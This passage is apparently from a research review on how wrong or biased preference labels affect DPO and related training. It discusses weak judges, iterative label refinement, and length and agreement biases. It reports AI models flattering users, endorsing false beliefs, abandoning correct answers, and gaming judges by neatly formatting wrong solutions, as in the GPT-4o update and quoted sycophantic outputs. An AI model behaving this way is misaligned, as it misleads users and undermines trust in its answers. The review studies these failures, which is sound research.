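The filter used scores from the same model that defined which labels were correct. A developer with such a model could simply fix the labels, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what filtering can do than to what it would achieve in practice.

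They also tried to keep the model from fitting the noise by setting β above or below its default of 0.5 and by increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A larger β generally did not help, and it sometimes lowered the win rate in summarisation with random or stochastic noise. Increasing dropout clearly made the results worse.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

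In practice, many errors come from judges who can't tell which answer is right. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, wanted to know what happens when people supervise models on tasks that are too hard for them. Such tasks rarely have known answers, so they used tasks that do and made the supervision poor. In most of the experiments, a small model supervised a larger one:

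| Task | Supervisor | Model in training | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Correct answers |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Correct answers |
| BIRD, database queries in SQL | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Queries that return the right result |
| SaferPaca, following safe instructions and refusing unsafe ones | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Win rate, with GPT-4o as judge |

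All the models started as base models. The supervisor trained on half of the questions, with correct answers, as both a demonstrator and a judge. The demonstrator learned to write solutions, then wrote them for the other half of the questions. The judge learned to pick the correct reference solution over attempts by earlier versions of the demonstrator.

Ye and colleagues trained the larger model with SFT on the small model's demonstrations, then with several rounds of DPO. In each round, the larger model generated six answers per question, which they grouped into three pairs for the judge to label. They kept only the 15% of labels about which the judge was most confident. With Gemma supervising Mistral on GSM8K, accuracy after one round of DPO was 36% with this filter and 32% without it.

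After SFT, the larger model outperformed its supervisor in all four settings, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. It still performed well below the same model trained on correct demonstrations, so DPO had plenty of room to improve it. But DPO improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

When Gemma supervised Mistral, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.9% after the first DPO round to 34.1% after the fourth. A fall of that size could be due to chance, but accuracy also fell between the first and fourth rounds with five other versions of DPO, including losses designed for noisy labels.

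To find the cause, Ye and colleagues replaced the judge on GSM8K with one that checked each answer against the correct solution. DPO then improved the model, even after SFT on the flawed demonstrations, and improved it more when they removed the wrong demonstrations before SFT. DPO had therefore failed because of the poor comparisons, though the poor demonstrations also made it less effective.

### The bind over β

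Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. Suppose the judge has learned to reward the tidy layout of reference solutions as well as correct steps. At first, training for a higher score may improve the model's mathematics. Later, the model can raise its score more by laying out wrong solutions neatly than by correcting them.

They tested this by varying β from 0.01 to 10 over four rounds of DPO, using labels from the perfect judge, the small model, or an even mixture of the two. A smaller β gave better results with perfect labels. With the small model's labels, a small β left the trained model less accurate than before DPO, and accuracy improved only within a narrow range of larger values.

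The SFT model has learned its supervisor's mistakes, and correcting them requires a large change. A small β allows that change but also lets the model learn the judge's mistakes, while a large β prevents both. When labels are unreliable, the best β is therefore one at which DPO achieves very little.

### Iterative label refinement

The alternative that Ye and colleagues propose uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead of training on the comparisons directly. They call it iterative label refinement (ILR). Here "label" means a demonstration. Each round has five steps:

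1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one copy of the base model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration. In mathematics, skip cases where the final answers match.
4. Replace the demonstration wherever the judge prefers the new answer. Replace at most 15% of the dataset in a round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
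5. Fine-tune a new model on the revised dataset, starting again from the base model.

Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat what it learned about a question, including the mistakes. On questions it has not seen, it is more likely to do better than the demonstrations.

A poor judge can still improve the data. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 questions, the demonstration is wrong and the new answer right on 100, and the reverse is true on 80. A judge who is right 65% of the time corrects 65 wrong demonstrations and replaces 28 right ones with wrong answers, for a net gain of 37. With these numbers, any judge who is right more than 44% of the time improves the data. If the new answers were less accurate than the demonstrations, the judge would need to be right more than half the time.

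These are the accuracies on GSM8K with Gemma supervising Mistral:

| Round | DPO | ILR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The final gap of 3.8 points is large enough to be significant in a paired test. ILR also did better than DPO in the other three settings. Replacing demonstrations without using the judge's comparisons made the models worse, so the comparisons were essential.

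A wrong comparison probably does less damage in ILR because it leaves only one wrong solution in the dataset, which a later round may replace, whereas DPO trains the model directly against the right solution. Starting again from the base model also stops errors from building up in the weights. After a single round, the ILR models had moved further from the original SFT model than the DPO models had, without the same loss of accuracy.

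Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people. Online workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations for general instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and had up to a minute for each preference comparison. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described a forest in nature that does not appear on maps. Another worker later replaced this with a model's answer about the machine-learning method.

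Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, ILR again beat DPO, this time on win rate. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a small β, and improved slowly with a large one. The results looked most like the earlier ones with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the workers were probably fairly good at comparing answers even in a hurry.

The study does not identify a noise rate at which DPO fails, because its label errors came from a judge rather than from flipping a controlled share of the labels. It does show a case where label quality determined whether DPO improved mathematical accuracy.

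### Noise across repeated rounds

The decline over four rounds raises the question of whether errors build up when developers repeat DPO. In iterative DPO, the latest model writes new answers and a judge labels them. The latest model usually also becomes the reference for the next round.

This weakens the hold of β. One fully trained round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, before rescaling. If every round learns the same reward $r$ and takes the previous model as its reference, the factors multiply, and after $k$ rounds

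$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model. Three rounds with β at 0.1 therefore allow as much movement as one round with β at 0.033. The limit that random flips place on the margin also starts afresh in each round, because the margin returns to zero.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds on Llama-3.2-3B with β at 0.1. The first round used 12,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. For later rounds, the reward model UltraRM-13B labelled the model's new answers. They flipped the same share of labels in every round and had GPT-4.1-nano compare the results with the SFT model:

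| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the score by 5.2 points in the first round and by 10.7 in the third. With 10% flipped, the reduction grew from 1.4 points to 4.2. The drops between rounds two and three are less certain, because they are only about two points on a test of 1,000 prompts. Fu and Xue also cite the steady fall at 70% as a sign that noise accumulates. But at that level most labels train the model to prefer worse answers, so more training should make it worse even if noise does not accumulate.

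Performance declined most clearly on prompts unlike the training data. With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts rose from 54.2% to 57.4%, then fell to 51.1% in the third round, when the average score from UltraRM also fell. UltraRM had supplied the original labels, so the fall in its score suggests that this was not ordinary over-optimisation. Without matching results for unflipped labels, we can't tell how much of the decline the flips caused.

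Restarting from the original model may prevent some of the build-up. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to show personality traits and then ran repeated cycles of DPO. Some traits grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial one. ILR also restarts from the original model, but this experiment studied traits rather than wrong labels.

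Real judges can also make different errors in later rounds. In mathematics, developers often sample many solutions to a problem and use one that passes an automatic checker as the chosen answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that sampling more solutions lets more wrong ones through. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model to solve and the checker accepts 2% of wrong solutions. The chance that at least one passes is 15% with 8 attempts and 73% with 64. Any answer chosen for that problem is wrong, so the errors collect on the hardest problems instead of spreading evenly across the data.

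Some developers use the model they are training as its own judge. In *CREAM* (2024), such models ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly. If the model makes the same mistakes in every round, they will not cancel out as random flips partly do.

### Why the two results on β disagree

Gao and colleagues found that a larger β did not protect against noise, whereas Ye and colleagues found that DPO needed one. The experiments differ in several ways:

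| | Gao and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T5-Large, 770 million parameters | Mistral 7B |
| Task | Summaries and dialogue | School mathematics |
| Measure | Win rate | Correct answers |
| Source of errors | Random draws | A small model's mistakes |
| Rounds of DPO | One | Four |
| β | 0.5 by default | 0.01 to 10 |

The source of the errors seems the most likely explanation. Random flips weaken the push towards better answers without changing its direction, so a larger β holds the model back from a change that is still useful on average. A weak judge's mistakes follow patterns, so they can push the model in a wrong direction, and they do more harm the further it moves. Even the stochastic and Gaussian noise in Gao and colleagues' study was drawn at random separately for each pair or answer, so it had no pattern for the model to learn.

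Luo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used a β of 0.01, the smallest value in Ye and colleagues' range, and found that randomly flipping labels reduced the win rate without causing a collapse. But they measured preference quality on general prompts, so the comparison with mathematics is loose.

The number of rounds probably matters too, since repeated rounds weaken the constraint imposed by β. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because Ye and colleagues saw over-optimisation after one round when β was small.

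Some of the remaining difference between the two studies may arise because they measured the same relationship over different ranges of β. A default of 0.5 is five times the value that Fu and Xue used. If the T5 model was already close to its reference, raising β further would have prevented little additional harm. Very large values also held back useful changes in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

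The tasks could also contribute, since a summary can change in many ways and remain good, while a small change can make a mathematical solution wrong. To test whether the pattern of errors is what matters, researchers could measure how often the small judge errs on GSM8K, flip the perfect judge's labels at random at the same rate, and train with each set of labels across the same values of β. If the pattern is what matters, a small β should do much more damage with the small judge's labels than with the randomly flipped ones.

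### How few experiments report task scores

Most experiments with deliberately wrong labels cannot show whether the model became worse at its tasks. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in safety training and found that DPO's win rate fell markedly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the response pair, and found that DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive of the methods tested. Neither result concerns mathematics, coding or knowledge.

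| Experiment | Wrong labels | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 5–50%, three kinds of noise | Win rate |
| Luo and colleagues | 10–30%, random | Win rate |
| *PLC-DPO* | 5–30%, random | Win rate |
| Fu and Xue | 10–70%, random, three rounds | Win rate, reward score |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 20%, random, on Mistral-7B | Win rate |
| *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* | Up to 40% | Win rate |
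| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Depends on the pair | Ranking accuracy, win rate |
| Ye and colleagues | A weak judge's mistakes | Mathematics, SQL, win rate |

Only one of these eight papers reports task scores, and it did not set the noise rate. The other seven don't show whether flipping 20% of the labels lowers a model's mathematical accuracy. *Learning Where It Matters* comes close, reporting GSM8K and ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral-7B trained on unaltered labels, but it gives only win rates for the same model trained on flipped labels.

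Outside DPO, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does report scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, under noisy rewards. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to a question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. When a reward model supplied the rewards, correcting for its estimated error rates raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 52.5% to 59.2%. Errors in the feedback can therefore lower a small model's mathematics score by several points, at least with this method.

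DPO on ready-made solutions seems much less sensitive to wrong labels. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematical solutions from a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The pairs covered all four combinations of right and wrong answers, including a wrong solution chosen over a right one. The model scored about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Choosing right over wrong gave the best result, but even the reversed pairs improved the score.

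Reversing every label therefore lowered the score by at most 1.1 points compared with correct labels. Geng and colleagues' fully reversed pairs also did little damage. If the loss grows roughly in proportion to the share of reversed labels, flipping 20% would lower the score by about 0.2 points, too little for most benchmarks to detect. Much of the gain must have come from something other than correctness, perhaps the way the chosen solutions set out their reasoning.

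These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of DPO under a weak judge. One possible reason is that the Mistral model had learned from flawed demonstrations and solved only about a third of its test problems, so it had much more to gain from accurate comparisons than a model that already solved 71%. It also trained on its own answers over repeated rounds, and its judge's mistakes probably followed a pattern.

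## Do consistent biases do more harm than random errors?

Random errors weaken the training signal for better answers, while a consistent bias also trains the model to give longer, more agreeable or more confident ones. For the same number of wrong labels, bias seems to damage a model's ability to rank answers more than random errors do. The evidence that bias lowers task capability is weaker.

### Why more data does not remove a bias

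Suppose a judge values quality but also likes length. Adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta q + b\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here Δq is how much better the first answer is, Δℓ is how much longer it is, and *b* is how many units of quality one unit of length is worth to the judge. For an unbiased judge, *b* is 0.

If an answer is one unit better than its rival but two units shorter, and *b* is 0.6, the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Since σ(−0.2) is 0.45, the judge chooses the worse answer 55% of the time.

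Random errors can make a single label nearly as unreliable. An unbiased judge would choose the better answer 73% of the time, since σ(1) is 0.73. If someone then flipped 40% of that judge's labels at random, the better answer would still win 55% of the time. The two cases are only ten points apart on one label, but they separate as labels accumulate. This is the chance that most of the labels favour the better answer:

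| Number of labels | 40% flipped at random | Length bias, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 82% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

Datasets rarely contain a thousand labels for one pair, but a model that learns general rules in effect pools the labels from similar pairs. With enough varied data, DPO's margins settle at Δq + *b*Δℓ, for the same reason they settle at a balance point under random flips.

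If a judge scores each answer by adding a length bonus to its quality, the bias reverses a ranking only when the longer answer is worse and the bonus outweighs the difference in quality. When the longer answer is better, the bias makes the label more reliable. The same judge can therefore do little harm on one dataset and a lot on another, depending on how often longer answers are worse.

A small β magnifies the result. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the answer with the higher learned reward over the other by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in learned reward. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.2 in the example multiplies the odds of the worse answer by 7.4. With an unbiased judge, training would have multiplied the odds of the better answer by about 22,000.

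### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out this amplification for any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not. Their main example is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They analyse reinforcement learning with a reward model, but its ideal outcome is the formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. If a share $p$ of the model's answers show the behaviour before training, the change in that share is

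$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that show the behaviour, $m_0$ is the average over those that do not, and $Z$ is the average over all answers.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost never shows the behaviour. Suppose agreeing with a false claim raises the reward by 0.2 and β is 0.1. A model that used to agree 20% of the time would agree 65% of the time after training, while one that used to agree 1% of the time would reach only 7%. The bias therefore has less effect on a model that consistently rejects false claims than on one that sometimes agrees with them.

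The reward gap comes only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each such pair. If the reward model can fit the judges' choices exactly, it favours agreement whenever this average is positive. The average can be negative even if judges prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few corrections that win overwhelmingly can outweigh many that lose narrowly.

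To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, the researchers used factual questions in which the user also stated a false belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the researchers sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Optimising against the same reward model can therefore make answers more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

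### Length and formatting

Judges' liking for long answers is well enough established that AlpacaEval 2 corrects for it, and the bold-headings experiment by Geng and colleagues showed how far DPO can carry a formatting habit. The most direct comparison of bias with random error is in *Learning Where It Matters*. Its researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random, and in the other they chose which labels to flip by length, so that the data came to favour shorter answers. They then measured how often each model ranked test pairs correctly:

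| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The scores do not fall steadily, so differences of two or three points probably mean little, but the gap at 10% is over ten points. Some of that gap may come from the test labels. If HH-RLHF's own labels favour longer answers, a model that has learned to prefer shorter ones also loses points for that preference.

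Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, performed well with random flips but fell below chance when labels were flipped by length, to 49.2% with 20% flipped and 44.9% with 40%. This may be because such methods give less weight to pairs that do not fit the general pattern, and when a bias sets that pattern, the correctly labelled pairs are the ones given less weight.

*When Human Preferences Flip* covers a case between random error and consistent bias. Its simulated errors depend on features of a pair such as the average length of the answers and the size of the gap between them, but not on which answer is longer, so the labels do not favour long or short answers overall. The simulation flips the label of every pair whose features give it a flip probability above a threshold. As a result, all the labels are wrong in some parts of the dataset, and adding more pairs of the same kind cannot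 correct them.

Flipping 10% of labels in this way lowered Pythia-1B's ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 61.8%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 51.9%, close to guessing. On a version of Anthropic's data with a much wider gap between the two answers, flipping 10% left ranking accuracy at 93.5% but cut the win rate against the SFT model from 87.0% to 34.1%. The trained model could still tell good answers from bad ones but wrote worse answers than before DPO. No matching run used random flips, so we can't tell how much of this damage came from the pattern of the errors.

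None of these experiments tested mathematics or knowledge after the flips, and evidence is mixed on how other labels that favour length affect task scores. GPT-4o's labels made Geng and colleagues' model wordier without changing its average task score, while the model in *CantoneseLLM v2* lost points over the format of its replies. R-DPO's low GSM8K score with Llama-3-8B suggests that correcting for length can also lower task scores, perhaps because worked solutions need the extra length.

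### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether preference labels are a source of sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. This model correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

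Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the human choice, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage. In the formula above, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a *b* of about 0.24, which is enough to reverse only close calls. But with β at 0.1, even that *b* would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by 11 in the ideal case.

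Agreement is often the right response, and those figures do not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in three datasets with human labels, using a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test cases.

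| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, whose annotators came from five countries. These figures are not adjusted for answer quality, so the effect of agreement alone is probably smaller.

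Much of the preference for agreeable answers also comes from cases where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user makes a correct factual claim. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, labellers chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena (by 23.4 percentage points) and HH-RLHF (by 3.4 points), but less often in Community Alignment (by 2.3 points). The bias therefore depends on who does the labelling, what they see and what their task is.

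Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a language model as the judge rather than training on these labels. The judge followed scoring instructions based on values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. For each of 20 values, they trained one model with instructions that emphasised the value and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite.

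After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts and the second on 36.9%. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end, which is what we would expect if a model keeps learning a consistent bias. It was still small, even though the researchers had picked the 20 values most likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. They did not test mathematics or knowledge in this experiment.

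Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results when they optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Keeping the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must also contribute.

### Confident tone and calibration

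Of the three biases, confident tone has the least evidence. Assertiveness was one of the 23 features in the HH-RLHF analysis, so the limit of about six points applies to it too. The closest test concerns persuasive writing. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, generated a convincing answer that endorsed it. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers higher than brief, correct ones 95% of the time. When the correct answer also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

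Crowd workers without internet access mostly preferred the truthful explanation, though less reliably on harder topics. The false answers were an extreme case, since each was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The brief corrections gave no details, so the 95% may reflect a preference for fuller answers as much as for persuasive ones.

Even a modest preference for confident answers could change a model's tone a great deal. Suppose the effect is as large as six points, β is 0.1, and the model at first hedges half its answers. In the ideal case, it would state about 92% of them without hedging after training, whether or not they were right.

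Calibration can also suffer when the labels are perfect. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a model gives the more probable of two answers a probability of 60%, and that answer is right 60% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A judge who always chooses the correct answer will choose the model's more probable answer in 60% of these pairs, so DPO settles at a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of the more probable answer by 58, and the model's confidence rises to 99%. If the model cannot distinguish the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right, its accuracy stays at 60%. With β at 1, confidence would rise only to 69%. Poor calibration after DPO is therefore not evidence of biased labels. Attributing it to them would require a comparison with a model trained on clean labels at the same β.

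An assistant's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to what it does next. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", even after stating high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. But the tests didn't compare these assistants with versions from before preference training, so we can't conclude that the training caused the behaviour.

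### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

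The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The people who give these ratings also wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worst when this happens, because raters who express a misconception in their prompt will favour answers that repeat it. They have not tested this, and the GPT-4o case can't confirm it because the update changed several things at once.

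OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the problem. Its automatic evaluations, which cover mathematics and coding as well as chat, "generally looked good", and the users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the other results.

The account gives no benchmark scores. Good results on the mathematics and coding tests would suggest that the model had not become much worse at either, but a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on several rewards rather than DPO on preference pairs.

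### Lost capability or changed style?

A biased model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the knowledge or may just have stopped using it. The strongest-looking evidence of a real loss comes from Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers and then either DPO or PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The researchers tested it before and after each stage:

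| Test | Average change after all training | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | No clear change | None |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% (worse) | SFT |
| Failure to recognise immoral actions | Down 31% (better) | SFT, then DPO or PPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% (worse) | SFT |
| Leaking private details | Up 12% (worse) | DPO or PPO |

The percentages appear to be relative changes. The failure rate on immoral actions, for example, fell from 56.8% to about 39%.

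Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the result on stereotypes, because models had to say whether they agreed with biased statements. The ethics result could have the same cause. In that test, models had to say whether an action was against human morality, and every action was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. A model that answered "yes" more often would do worse on stereotypes and better on ethics without any change in its knowledge or values.

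The drop in TruthfulQA scores is harder to explain this way, since models had to pick one of four or five answers. But most of the drop came from SFT, which doesn't compare preferred and rejected responses. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on less biased labels. It shows that training small models on HH-RLHF can make them less truthful, but doesn't establish that bias in the preference labels was the cause.

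The other reading has better-controlled evidence, although it comes from SFT and not from preference training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the model's answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the result, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average:

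| Test | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedQA, medical questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 4.9 |

When users also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Yet scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, with one exception. Fine-tuning two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style did little harm and sometimes reduced errors, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not fine-tuning itself.

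Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed two of the original models to be warm, without any further training. Errors again rose, though less consistently than after training, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Instructions don't change a model's weights, so the models still had the facts they failed to give.

Whether a model has lost a fact or is deferring to the user matters little to someone who asks a medical question and gets the wrong answer. Scores fell on TriviaQA and MedQA, which have checkable answers, so by that measure task capability did fall. A developer who tested only MMLU and GSM8K would have missed the drop, much as OpenAI's evaluations missed the change in GPT-4o. Asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong suggestion from the user, would help to distinguish lost knowledge from deference.

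Bias probably does more harm when it concerns correctness itself, as it may have done with the small judge in Ye and colleagues' mathematics experiment. A bias towards warm or long answers does not change most judgements about mathematics.

Small models may also be more vulnerable to consistent biases. The exception in the warmth experiment was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest of the five models, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU but had no comparable loss on GSM8K. One model's result on one benchmark is weak evidence that size matters, but the loss is far too large to be chance on the full test. It is a reason to look closely at small base models trained on flattering, authoritative or persuasive versions of UltraFeedback.

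## What do experiments with small base models show?

Small models are cheap to train, so students and small laboratories can run experiments on them that would cost too much on large ones. The experiment closest to this report's question is a Stanford course project that used DPO to train a small model on stylised answers. The model's test scores fell by less than three points on average. Its accuracy seemed to fall by more than half, but the figures behind that result are rankings rather than test scores.

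### The Stanford project

Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025), in *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization*, asked whether flawed preferences change how training behaves or make a model worse at its tasks. They started with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, and gave it SFT on about 460,000 examples from the public smol-smoltalk dataset. They then used DPO to make four models. One was trained on unmodified UltraFeedback. For the other three, Gemma 3 12B rewrote the chosen answers in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive style, following instructions meant to preserve their content. The rejected answers stayed the same.

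The models picked up these styles, sometimes to an absurd degree. When a user asked how to apply a function to every element of a Python list, the sycophantic model correctly named `map()` but surrounded the answer with praise and told the user "You're absolutely right", although the user had only asked a question. The persuasive model recommended software, saying "Trust me" and claiming to have used it countless times, but gave no code. The authoritative model wrote short, confident statements and repeated itself, but otherwise resembled the model trained on plain UltraFeedback.

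Two judges assessed the answers. GPT-4o mini rated answers to 200 prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, relevance, factuality and harmlessness. It gave the SFT model the highest scores on all four and the sycophantic model the lowest. The other three DPO models came in between, with the persuasive one slightly ahead. The second judge, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, compared each model with the original base model on 50 prompts:

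| Model | Win rate against the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 71–93% |
| UltraFeedback | 82% | 71–93% |
| Authoritative | 54% | 40–68% |
| Persuasive | 40% | 26–54% |
| Sycophantic | 26% | 14–38% |

With so few prompts, only the sycophantic model is clearly worse than the base model. The reward model scored the plain UltraFeedback model level with SFT, but GPT-4o mini scored it well below SFT and about the same as the base model.

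### A fall from 0.78 to 0.30

Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira measured task capability by running all six models on five tests from the HELM suite: MMLU, HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), NaturalQuestions (questions that people typed into a search engine) and QuAC (questions asked in a conversation about a text). They report an accuracy of 0.78 for the SFT model, 0.56 after DPO on UltraFeedback, 0.30 for the authoritative model, 0.40 for the sycophantic model and 0.68 for the persuasive model. They describe the sycophantic model's result as a 49% drop in accuracy.

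None of these figures is a share of correct answers. Each is what HELM calls a mean win rate: the share of the other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. Six models and five tests give each model 25 comparisons. The raw scores in the project's appendix are enough to recalculate the results. These are the numbers of models beaten on each test, with a tie counting as half:

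| Model | MMLU | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | QuAC | HellaSwag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Authoritative | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.5 |

Dividing by 25 gives 0.78 for SFT and 0.30 for the authoritative model, exactly as published. The other four figures also match. The raw scores look very different:

| Model | MMLU | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | QuAC | HellaSwag | Mean score | Mean win rate |
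|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.462 | 0.590 | 0.623 | 0.290 | 0.467 | 0.486 | 0.28 |
| SFT | 0.478 | 0.650 | 0.619 | 0.332 | 0.490 | 0.514 | 0.78 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.476 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.56 |
| Authoritative | 0.460 | 0.650 | 0.598 | 0.256 | 0.477 | 0.488 | 0.30 |
| Sycophantic | 0.469 | 0.630 | 0.585 | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.490 | 0.40 |
| Persuasive | 0.470 | 0.710 | 0.573 | 0.298 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.68 |

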